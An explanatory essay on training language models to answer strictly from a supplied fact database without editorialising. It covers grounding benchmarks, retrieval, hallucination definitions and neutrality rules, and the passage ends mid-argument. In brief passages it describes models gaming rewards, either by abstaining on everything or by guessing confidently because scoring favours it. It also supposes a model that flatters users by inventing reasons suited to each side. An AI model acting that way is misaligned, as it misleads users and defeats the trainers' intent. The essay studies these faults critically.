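# Training language models to answer from a fact database without editorialising, and how this differs from output guardrails

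## What the proposal is and the terms it needs

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many services now use such a model to answer people's questions about a set of records, such as a company's policies or a city's transport statistics. The answers go wrong in two largely unrelated ways. The model sometimes states something that the records do not contain, and sometimes reports the records correctly but adds a verdict that nobody asked for.

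The proposal is to deal with both faults by training the model to answer from the store of facts. This gives the model a disposition to answer that way, which means only that training has made such answers more likely and others less likely. The usual alternative is to leave the model unchanged and add an *output guardrail*, a separate component that inspects the finished answer and passes, flags, rewrites or blocks it.

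The *fact database* is the store of information the answer is supposed to be based on. It may be a curated table, a knowledge graph (a network of people, places and things with labelled links between them) or an indexed collection of documents. A claim is *supported*, or *grounded*, if it follows from the records supplied, whether or not those records are true. It is *factual* if it is true, whatever the records contain. *Editorialising* means adding, in one's own voice, a verdict, loaded wording, a slanted selection of facts or an interpretation that the records do not establish. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or replying that the records do not contain the answer.

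### An invented example

Suppose someone asks "Did the bus-fare cut work?" and the database holds four records. The city, the records and the answers are invented.

- Record 1: The fare fell from 2.00 to 1.50.
- Record 2: Trips rose 6% in the next twelve months.
- Record 3: Trips in a neighbouring city with unchanged fares rose 5%.
- Record 4: The transport authority's report calls the cut "a bold success".

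Here are five answers that a model might give.

| | Answer | What is right or wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Trips rose 6% in the year after the cut. In a neighbouring city with unchanged fares they rose 5%. The records do not show what the cut caused." | Right: the records support every claim, and the answer stops where they stop. |
| B | "Trips rose 9% after the cut." | Wrong: Record 2 gives 6%. |
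| C | "The bold cut paid off, with trips up 6%." | The figure is right, but "bold" and "paid off" are verdicts in the model's own voice. |
| D | "The fare fell from 2.00 to 1.50, and trips rose 6% in the next twelve months." | Every word has support, but the missing neighbour makes the cut look like the cause. |
| E | "I cannot answer that." | Nothing in it is false or slanted, but it withholds figures that the records hold. |

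The adjective in Answer C probably comes from Record 4. A model could use that record properly by writing that the transport authority calls the cut a bold success, which is a supported claim about the authority. Answer C instead repeats the praise without attributing it to the authority.

Answer A also does not claim that the cut added one percentage point (six minus five). That claim assumes that the two cities would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which no record covers. The question also doesn't define "work". If every trip is charged at the full single fare, takings fell by about a fifth (1.50 × 1.06 = 1.59, against 2.00 before), so someone who cares about revenue could conclude from the same records that the cut failed. A model that chooses a measure of success without saying so has already begun to editorialise.

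### How training changes the answers

A language model contains billions of numbers, called *weights*, which determine how likely each word is to come next after any given text. Training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more likely.

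*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what pre-training alone produces, using the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only pre-training, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives the name, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the right name, and the further training visibly changed the text around it.

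Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that pre-training trains a model to produce likely text without enforcing that the text is correct. Given the bus question, a model at that stage would presumably continue with what people tend to write about fare cuts, including their opinions.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the same next-word training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Here, each example would contain a question, the records and an answer like A, and the model would learn to imitate such answers word by word. C never appears in the examples, so nothing in them marks it as worse than A.

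A *preference pair*, which fills that gap, is two answers to one question, with the better one marked. A pair that sets A above B pushes the model towards the figures in the records, and a pair that sets A above C pushes it away from verdicts. *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment* (Naseem, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes the source document in every pair, along with the conversation and the response. "Trips rose 6%" is a good answer given these four records and a bad one given a database with another figure, so pairs without the records could teach the model to repeat the figure instead of checking the records.

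In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own answers. Each answer gets a score, the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a second model trained on preference pairs to predict which answer people would choose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used human preferences in this way to fine-tune GPT-3, its large model at the time. The score can also come from a *checker*, a model that judges whether given passages support or contradict a sentence. Chen's group uses a checker that compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Answer B would get 0, but Answer C might well get 1, since no record contradicts "paid off". This kind of reward discourages invented figures but does little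 about editorialising.

Naseem and colleagues give an example of how the choice of reward can change a model's answer. They trained the same small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with different rewards and gave each version the same passage about the River Welland in England. A user asked for the water temperature at the river's mouth, which the passage does not give. The version trained with a reward for general helpfulness answered "15 degrees Celsius", while the version trained with a reward for grounded answers replied that the temperature "is not provided in the given document". They chose this exchange to illustrate the difference, so it does not show how often the difference appears.

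A reward only approximates what the trainers want, and a model trained hard on it tends to find ways to score well without doing what they want. A model that loses points only for contradictions could learn to give Answer E to everything. Trainers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward for drifting from the starting model. It is named after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the difference between two probability distributions it uses. To calculate it, trainers take the text the model has just written and compare its probability under the current weights with its probability under the starting weights. Lambert explains that a heavy penalty keeps the model close to where it began, while a light one gives it more freedom to increase its reward.

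Calling the result a disposition implies that it holds for databases and questions that training never covered. An experiment recounted by Lambert gives some reason to expect reinforcement learning to do better here than supervised fine-tuning. Models learned to follow street routes given as compass directions and were then tested on routes given as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the new routes from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. Following street routes is very different from reporting transport statistics, though, so the result is better treated as a reason to test grounding on unfamiliar databases than as a prediction of the outcome.

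### Retrieval and the other places to intervene

A large database does not fit into a single input, so something has to select the relevant records. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, fetches passages from a store and gives them to the model together with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage and each question into a list of numbers. The retriever picks the passages whose numbers best match those of the question, and the generator, the model that writes, works from the question and those passages. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) still describes the method as enriching the input with relevant outside knowledge.

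This arrangement stores facts both in the model's weights, where nobody can easily read or correct a single fact, and in a document index, which an operator can inspect and replace as the world changes. Retrieving from the index helps with accuracy. When evaluators compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz clues, they judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the clue generated without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

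But the model still draws on facts stored in its weights. On a set of real search queries, Lewis's system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases in which no retrieved passage contained it. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems that can only extract text, and for many uses it is. Under the proposal, these answers are a problem because a reader who checks them against the records will find no support for them, even though they are correct. Naseem's group points out that retrieval doesn't guarantee that the model will stick to what it has retrieved.

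Someone who wants Answer A can intervene at several places. Better retrieval ensures that Record 3 reaches the model; without that record, training cannot produce the comparison with the neighbouring city. A prompt can tell the model to use only the records and give no opinion, which works to the extent that earlier training has made the model follow instructions. Training changes the weights, so the behaviour no longer depends on somebody remembering to ask for it. Finally, an output check can stop Answer B before it reaches the reader. Most working systems will need several of these, so the argument for training must show what it adds to the others.

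The database can be used during training or when the model answers a question. Chen and colleagues train *against* a document store, meaning that they use documents to score the model's answers during training. In their tests on short questions, the trained model answers from its weights, and it has learned to write "I don't know" when they hold too little information. A different approach is to have the model read the records with each question and confine itself to them. Good results for one approach are only indirect evidence about the other.

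### Early systems that cited evidence

Researchers have trained models to show their evidence since the early years of training on human preferences. Lambert lists two such systems, WebGPT and GopherCite, among the early uses of preference training. Both use models that are long out of date, but their designs illustrate the problem clearly.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and it then wrote an answer from the question and those passages. It could also end without answering if the question was nonsensical or controversial. The researchers used about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser for supervised fine-tuning. They used about 21,500 human comparisons between answers mainly to train a reward model, and used its scores with a KL penalty in reinforcement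 learning. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" 69% of the time.

The references were meant to help the raters. Judging whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expertise and much research. Judging whether a set of sources supports a claim is much easier, and it is also easier to write a procedure on which raters will agree. Nakano and colleagues also recognised the drawbacks. The reward favours references that raters find convincing, even when they are not a fair sample of the evidence, and WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, like the one in "Did the bus-fare cut work?"

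DeepMind's GopherCite followed a few months later. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to answer questions from pages returned by Google Search and support each answer with a quotation. The software restricted the model's output while it was quoting so that the quotation matched the page word for word. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that met both criteria, trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs, and then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

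In the best configurations, answers passed both tests for 80% of 115 short factual questions and for 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. The system could reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, the pass rates among those attempted rose above 90% for the factual questions and above 80% for the explanation questions.

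Much of the gain in these headline figures came from choosing among drafts rather than from the model's disposition. To reach 80%, the system drafted 64 answers and the reward model picked one. When only the first answer was used, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 50.4% on the short questions and reinforcement learning scored 60.9%, with overlapping margins of error. WebGPT shows the same pattern. Raters preferred its reinforcement-learning version to the version that had only imitated people 58% of the time, and preferred its best-of-64 version to that same baseline 68% of the time. Picking among finished drafts does not change the model's weights and is more like an output check than training.

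Menick and colleagues also tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, and 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

Their reward model received the question, the answer and the chosen quotation, but never the full page. If it scored Answer D with Record 2 as the quotation, nothing in its input would show that Record 3 exists. Menick's group lists cherry-picked quotations among the method's limits and suggests using a second model to look for evidence against the claim. In the bus case, the second model would have to find the neighbouring city.

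## Supported by the database, true, and believed by the model

GopherCite's answer about Red Bull and wings was false, even though it had a matching quotation. Lewis's retrieval system gave correct answers that no retrieved passage contained. Support and truth are therefore separate properties. Whether the model would make the claim without being given any records is a third property, separate from both. "Belief" is a convenient word for this third property, as long as it means only that the weights make the claim the likely answer.

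On some matters a model has no belief in this sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Each of the three properties can hold alone:

- **Only supported.** A database contains the statement that Oscar Wilde discovered quantum mechanics. An answer that repeats it has support, but it is false, and a model would hardly come up with it unaided.
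- **Only true.** A strike held down bus trips in the neighbouring city, and nobody wrote it down. Neither the records nor the weights contain this.
- **Only believed.** A model has read many web pages claiming that people use a tenth of their brains, and it repeats this to a user whose database covers nothing but buses.

Claims with two of the three properties are more common in practice. If a fare changed last month, the new fare is supported by the database and true, but the model still believes the old one. The harder case is a claim that is supported and believed but false, perhaps because the same mistake was copied into the database and the training text. Neither training nor a checker that reads the same records will catch the mistake, because nothing in the system contradicts it.

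Researchers usually sort such errors into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations, but they define the terms differently. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as plausible information that the supplied text does not substantiate. Kalai's group reserves the term for output that contradicts the prompt. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has only one. If a model writes that trips rose 6% "helped by a mild winter" and no record mentions the weather, the explanation is an intrinsic hallucination under He's definition but not under Kalai's.

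Extrinsic hallucination is harder to place. Chen and colleagues define it as output that nobody could verify from the training data, while He's group defines it as output inconsistent with real-world knowledge. Being backed by the training data overlaps with being true and with being believed by the model, but it differs from both because training data contains falsehoods and a model doesn't retain everything in it. Intrinsic hallucination, as He's group uses the term, means unsupported output, so it includes correct facts that a model adds from memory.

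### Hard cases for "supported"

Saying that a supported claim "follows" from the records doesn't settle whether it can combine records or rely on unstated assumptions. The claim "Trips grew faster than in the neighbouring city" follows from Record 2 (6%) and Record 3 (5%) together, but from neither alone. It should count as supported, although Record 3 gives no period, so the comparison assumes that both figures cover the same twelve months. He's checker is stricter. It accepts a claim only if a single input statement means the same thing, so it rejects even sound conclusions drawn from several statements.

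Arithmetic raises a similar problem. "The fare fell by a quarter" follows from Record 1, since 0.50 is a quarter of 2.00. The database supports "Takings fell by about a fifth" only if the sentence adds the condition that every passenger pays the full single fare.

Some background knowledge is unavoidable. Answer A has "year" where Record 2 has "twelve months", and no record equates the two. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by accepting claims that "do not require grounding". But "lower fares attract passengers" also sounds like common knowledge, and it answers the user's question. A workable rule is to let background knowledge settle what words mean, but to require a record for any disputable claim that bears on the answer.

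Finally, some sentences add almost no information, such as "The city cut its bus fares, which affected passengers" when the user's question already assumes the cut. These sentences pass any test of support and would still pass with the database deleted, so deleting the records and checking again is a decent way to spot them.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore (2023) introduced the usual way of measuring support in long answers, and VeriScore (2024) restricted it to claims that a source could confirm or refute. Here are the steps, applied to Answer B, "Trips rose 9% after the cut."

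1. Split the answer into claims that each make one checkable statement. Answer B yields three: there was a fare cut, trips rose after it, and the rise was 9%.
2. Fetch evidence for each claim. With four records this takes no search. Chen's group, scoring long answers, fetched ten chunks of 100 words from documents about the subject.
3. Have a checker judge each claim against the evidence. Record 1 supports the cut. Record 2 supports the rise and contradicts the 9%.
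4. Divide the supported claims by all the claims. Answer B gets 2/3, or 67%.

The checker can be a large general model, as in Chen's tests, or a small one built for the job, such as MiniCheck (2024).

A score of 67% is generous for an answer whose only piece of news is wrong, and Answer B would have scored 0 out of 1 if step 1 had left the sentence whole. He et al. note that whole sentences can mix supported and unsupported material, while the smallest fragments often lack the context needed to check them. They settle for short statements that make sense alone. Some wording never becomes a claim. Metaphors are hard to verify, and an extractor could easily drop the "bold" in Answer C, leaving the checker with nothing to mark as unsupported.

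The supported share is a *precision* score, and precision alone rewards silence. An answer with one safe claim gets 100%, and Answer E makes no claims about buses, so it contains no errors. He's group therefore adds *recall*:

- precision = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- recall = input statements that the answer contains ÷ all input statements
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

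F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it still ranks the answers wrongly in the bus example. Answer D repeats Records 1 and 2, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Answer A also covers two of the four records, but it adds that the records do not show what the cut caused. No single record means the same as that sentence, so a strict checker rejects it, and A's precision drops to 67%. F1 is then 67% for D and 57% for A. The misleading answer scores higher because recall treats important and unimportant records alike, and because a true remark about what the database lacks has no record to match.

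### How often models stray from a list of statements

PIC-Bench, a benchmark from He's group, measures how well models keep to their input when the task is as easy as possible. *Precise information control* means writing from a list of short statements without adding to them. In the full setting, the text must include every statement. In the partial setting, which suits jobs like summarising, the model may pick the relevant ones. The lists contain no duplicates or contradictions. The benchmark has about 1,200 examples in eight tasks, six full and two partial, and the average list length ranges from 12.5 to 63.5 statements, depending on the task.

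The abstract reports that state-of-the-art models of the time "still intrinsically hallucinate in over 70% of outputs". That figure comes from the full setting, where GPT-4o, the better of the two commercial models, reached a perfect F1 in 27.9% of its outputs. Omitting a statement also prevents a perfect F1, so the remaining 72% includes omissions as well as inventions and distortions. In the partial setting, which does not penalise omissions, GPT-4o produced at least one unsupported claim in 32.3% of outputs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 34.8%. These rates are still poor for such a simple task, but they are less than half the figure in the abstract.

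Longer answers are much less likely to be perfect. GPT-4o was perfect on 47.3% of simplified explanations, whose lists averaged 12.5 statements, and on 7.7% of biographies, whose lists averaged 50.5. If each claim independently had a 97% chance of being right, a twenty-claim answer would be free of errors only 54% of the time.

The Oscar Wilde example comes from one of the full tasks. The researchers took statements about famous people and swapped in another famous name, so that Wilde is given Schrödinger's career in physics. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 94.0% on the original biographies to 74.6% on the swapped ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fell from 83.5% to 23.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 93.1% to 1.0%. Claude's score fell mostly because it refused to write the false biographies. PIC-Bench counts these refusals as failures because it scores support, but someone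 who cared about truth would consider Claude's result the best of these. He and colleagues acknowledge that giving the user's input complete priority is an extreme stance that will not suit every use.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to keep to its input, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference pairs. The resulting model, PIC-LM, compares with the others as follows.

| | Average F1, full setting | Outputs with perfect F1 | Average precision, partial setting | Outputs with perfect precision |
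|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| Same model after fine-tuning only | 81.9% | 11.7% | 87.6% | 57.8% |
| PIC-LM | 91.0% | 28.0% | 93.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 67.7% |

An 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o on the averages, and a separate model that graded how well the outputs followed instructions rated PIC-LM slightly above the Llama model it came from (3.92 against 3.75 out of 5). Training on preference pairs raised average precision but lowered the share of outputs with no unsupported claims, shown in the last column, where GPT-4o stayed well ahead. That share is probably the figure that matters most to a reader who needs to rely on a whole answer. All the figures also depend on GPT-4o mini as the checker, and He's group concedes that it may make more mistakes than the full GPT-4o.

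Better support can make answers truer if the supporting statements are checked first. In one test, a larger Llama model drafted lists of people born in a given place, checked its draft and kept the claims that passed. A small model then wrote the final answer from those claims. According to Google Search, 65.9% of the claims in the answer were correct when the original Llama 8B wrote it, compared with 86.0% when PIC-LM did.

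### Answering from a document: the leaderboard

PIC-Bench gives models tidy statements, whereas most users give them documents. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests models on documents with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Cheng's group kept these prompts for version 2 but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 now both read each answer and fail it if it contains even one ungrounded claim. They also fail answers that are grounded but useless, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

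The same leaderboard also tests memory with 2,104 factual questions that the model must answer without documents or search. The table shows both scores for selected models as of December 2025.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
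| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Models that recall more facts can be worse at keeping to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 recalled far more of the answers than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its responses stayed within the document about half as often. Newer models were not reliably better at grounding either. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost twenty points below GPT-5. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The leading models of autumn 2026 are newer than all of these, so the scores are a baseline for them rather than a current ranking.

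I would not read much into gaps of a few points, because the judges are shaky.

Cheng's group compared two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 answers. The counts here are inferred from the published precision and recall. People rated 252 answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. Gemini caught 33 of the ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 42 of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with people more often than either model did.

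If those error rates carried over to the leaderboard, a model that never strayed from the document would score about 78%, so the best models could already be close to the highest achievable score. But the rates can't carry over exactly, since a model that always strayed would then score about 42%, and o3 scored less than that, perhaps because the judges also disqualify vague answers.

The benchmark also excludes most of the hard cases above. Its prompt writers had instructions to leave out mathematics, logical reasoning and questions about an author's tone or intent. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine Records 2 and 3 correctly.

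### Why scoring can teach a model to guess

Kalai's group offers an explanation for why models answer questions without any basis for an answer, and part of it concerns pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and many appear in the training text just once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

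The proof uses the model as a classifier, labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If this classifier cannot separate true birthdays from false ones, the model must also generate false ones, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests award marks explains why later training doesn't teach a model to admit the gaps in its knowledge. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. However small *p* is, a model that always guesses will on average outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

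They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its average score is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 points on average by guessing under ordinary marking, but would now lose 3 (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), so it does better to abstain.

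The search test on the FACTS leaderboard shows how much the scoring rule can affect the ranking. GPT-5 answered 77.7% of the questions correctly and declined 9.1%, leaving 13.2% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 73.2% correctly and declined 16.9%, leaving 9.9% wrong. GPT-5 ranks higher on accuracy, but Claude would rank higher if each wrong answer lost 2 points, although neither model was told of any such penalty.

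Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. Answer A's last sentence, which says the records do not show what the cut caused, would get no marks on a test that expects a yes or a no. The mathematics establishes only which behaviour scores best. It is plausible that developers tune their models towards such scores and that this is why the guessing persists, but Kalai's group offers no training experiment to show it.

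Readers can't easily pick out the guesses by tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The study also included questions that lacked necessary context, much as "Did the bus-fare cut work?" lacks a measure of success. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions but stated their assumptions or pointed out what was missing in only 27.

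## What counts as editorialising

Answer D gets full marks for precision but is still misleading because it leaves out the neighbouring city. To catch this fault, the definition of editorialising has to cover misleading omissions as well as unsupported claims.

The definition at the start covers verdicts, loaded wording, slanted selection and interpretations the records do not establish. False balance and unrequested moral advice also count as editorialising.

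| Kind | Example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in the model's own voice | "The cut paid off." (Answer C) | No record sets a measure of success. |
| Loaded wording | "The bold cut" (Answer C) | "Bold" adds approval and no information. |
| Interpretation or causal claim | "The cut brought in 6% more trips." | Record 2 puts the rise after the cut, and no record gives its cause. |
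| Slanted selection | Answer D | The missing record would change what a reader concludes. |
| False balance | "Opinions differ on whether the fare fell." | Record 1 gives both fares and no record disputes them. |
| Unrequested moral advice | "Cities should put poorer passengers first." | The user asked what happened, not what cities owe to whom. |

Loaded wording is easy to miss when the loaded word is a verb. An essay from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, compares three ways of reporting that a man called Smith believes something. "Fervently believed" leaves open whether he is right, "convinced himself" suggests that he is wrong, and "realized" implies that he is right. "The authority realised that the cut had worked" therefore implies that the cut did work, although it looks like a report of the authority's opinion. A checker that finds the authority's praise in Record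 4 might well pass the sentence.

Slanted selection and false balance are opposite errors. A model that learns to add a second viewpoint to every answer will correct some cases of slanted selection, but it will produce false balance wherever the records all agree.

### Unsupported and editorial are separate faults

Four of the five bus answers fill the four possible combinations. (Answer E makes no claims about buses.)

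| | Neutral | Editorial |
|---|---|---|
| **Every claim supported** | Answer A | Answer D |
| **At least one claim unsupported** | Answer B | Answer C |

Answer B gives the wrong figure in the same neutral tone as Answer A. A neutral answer can also be false even when the database fully supports it. If the authority miscounted and trips actually rose 2%, Answer A repeats the error without any slant.

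The two faults overlap because verdicts and causal claims usually lack support as well. Training a model to stay with its records should therefore remove some of them. It will be less effective at removing words like "bold", which a claim extractor may drop, and it will not correct Answer D, which contains no unsupported statement.

At least, it contains none on the surface. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a "pedantic mode" benchmark that would extract every claim a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, then score each against sources. A careful reader could take Answer D to mean that the cut caused the rise. No record supports that, so this scoring would move Answer D to the lower row of the table. Whoever builds the benchmark will have to decide which implications a careful reader draws, and people who disagree about bus fares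 may also disagree about those implications.

### Wikipedia's working rules

Wikipedia has the most developed working definition of editorialising. Its volunteer editors have to keep the encyclopedia neutral even though anyone can change it. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wikipedia's neutral-point-of-view policy in five rules. Here is each one applied to the bus records.

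- **Avoid stating opinions as facts.** Answer C breaks this rule, and attributing the praise to the transport authority would put it right.
- **Avoid stating seriously contested assertions as facts.** If a second report in the database called the cut a failure, an answer would have to attribute both assessments.
- **Avoid stating facts as opinions.** "The authority believes that the fare fell to 1.50" casts doubt on something that nobody disputes.
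- **Prefer nonjudgmental language.** This rule carries the policy's explicit instruction not to editorialise.
- **Indicate the relative prominence of opposing views.** Views get space in proportion to their standing in reliable published sources. A fringe view may get none.

Under the policy, a writer can handle an opinion by attributing it or by replacing it with the facts behind it. With the second method, "the best baseball player" becomes the player with the highest batting average over certain years, and Answer C would give the two growth figures instead of saying "paid off".

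Wikipedia's Manual of Style also has a list of words to watch. Under puffery, it includes "legendary", "visionary" and "innovative", but exempts quotations, which editors should reproduce faithfully. Under editorialising, it lists adverbs such as "notably" and "unfortunately", and linking words that imply a relationship the sources do not establish. The "but" in "Trips rose 6%, but in a neighbouring city they rose 5%" suggests that the rise was unimpressive, and Answer A uses a full stop instead.

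An answer can editorialise through its wording, its omissions or the conclusions it adds. According to Wikipedia's NPOV tutorial, an article can use neutral language throughout and still omit important points of view, as Answer D does. Wikipedia applies the NPOV policy alongside two others, one requiring that readers can verify the material and one banning original research. The second rules out the causal claim in the table above, since an editor may not add a conclusion that no source draws.

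Wikipedia's rule on prominence works poorly for a closed database. Wikipedia's editors can look for more sources, but the bus database holds only one assessment, written by the authority that made the cut. Weighting views by their share of the records would give all the space to the authority's praise. A model confined to those records can do little more than attribute the praise and add that the database contains no independent assessment.

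Wikipedia editors argue even when the rules are clear. Ashkinaze's group cites earlier research that counted 142 rewrites of 39 facts in the article on clean coal technology over three years. Another study it cites estimated that 40% of Wikipedia edits go into coordination between editors, such as reaching consensus. This arguing is part of what makes Wikipedia neutral, and a model that answers alone in a few seconds has no equivalent process.

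### What developers and governments count as a fault

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the company's rules for model behaviour, which include a principle called "Seek the truth together" that models should not steer users with an agenda. The post also sets out a chain of command in which users and developers can override most of the guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules a user can override, so an opinion counts as a fault only when the user has not asked for one.

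OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update to the text on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for a question like "Did the bus-fare cut work?" Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further revision dated 29 October 2026.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) turns the principle into a measurement with an operational definition of political bias. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to OpenAI's summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide listing. It scores answers on five axes, which Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* summarises. The bus examples in this table are invented.

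| Axis | What counts as a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint | "Only someone who never takes the bus would think that." |
| User escalation | Mirroring or amplifying the user's stance | The user calls the cut wasteful and the model calls it a disgrace. |
| Personal political expression | Giving the model's own opinion | "The city was right to do it." |
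| Asymmetric coverage | Presenting perspectives in an unbalanced way | Answer D |
| Political refusals | Avoiding a political question unnecessarily | Answer E |

OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It also reported 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. The Decoder reported that strongly liberal prompts still drew more bias than conservative ones, though the gap appeared smaller than in earlier models. OpenAI designed this test and ran it on its own models, and it has since released several newer ones.

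*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticises the five axes for not measuring accuracy. Answer B would pass all five. For the axis on asymmetric coverage, someone must also first decide which questions have more than one legitimate side. Otherwise, a grader could mark down a plain answer to a settled question and reward false balance.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead uses a method called "Paired Prompts" to check whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. A model would be at fault if, for instance, it wrote a full essay for one side and three hedged sentences for the other. The test also scores whether answers acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the model refuses. Comparing the two answers reveals favouritism that neither would show alone. The method is less effective against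 a model that flatters everyone. Such a model could look perfectly even-handed if it invented reasons for the cut's success when a supporter asked and for its failure when an opponent asked.

Anthropic has also published some of the character traits it uses in training. One, written in the model's voice, includes the statement "my role is to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs", which is directly relevant to unrequested moral advice. Under the company's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should keep its views on contested political questions to itself by default and prefer neutral terms over loaded ones. It should also avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

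Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires language models bought by US federal agencies to meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, models must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put the principles into contracts.

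This last rule depends partly on the developer's intention. If two models gave the same slanted answer, only one whose developer intended the slant would breach the ban on encoded judgements, and an inspector who saw only the answer could not tell which model that was. The order treats truth and neutrality as separate requirements, which matches the two-by-two table better than OpenAI's five axes do.

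### The objection that neutrality is impossible

Critics of neutrality, in journalism as much as in computing, argue that choosing what to report is already a judgement. Applied to a fact database, the argument runs like this:

1. Any answer shorter than the database leaves something out.
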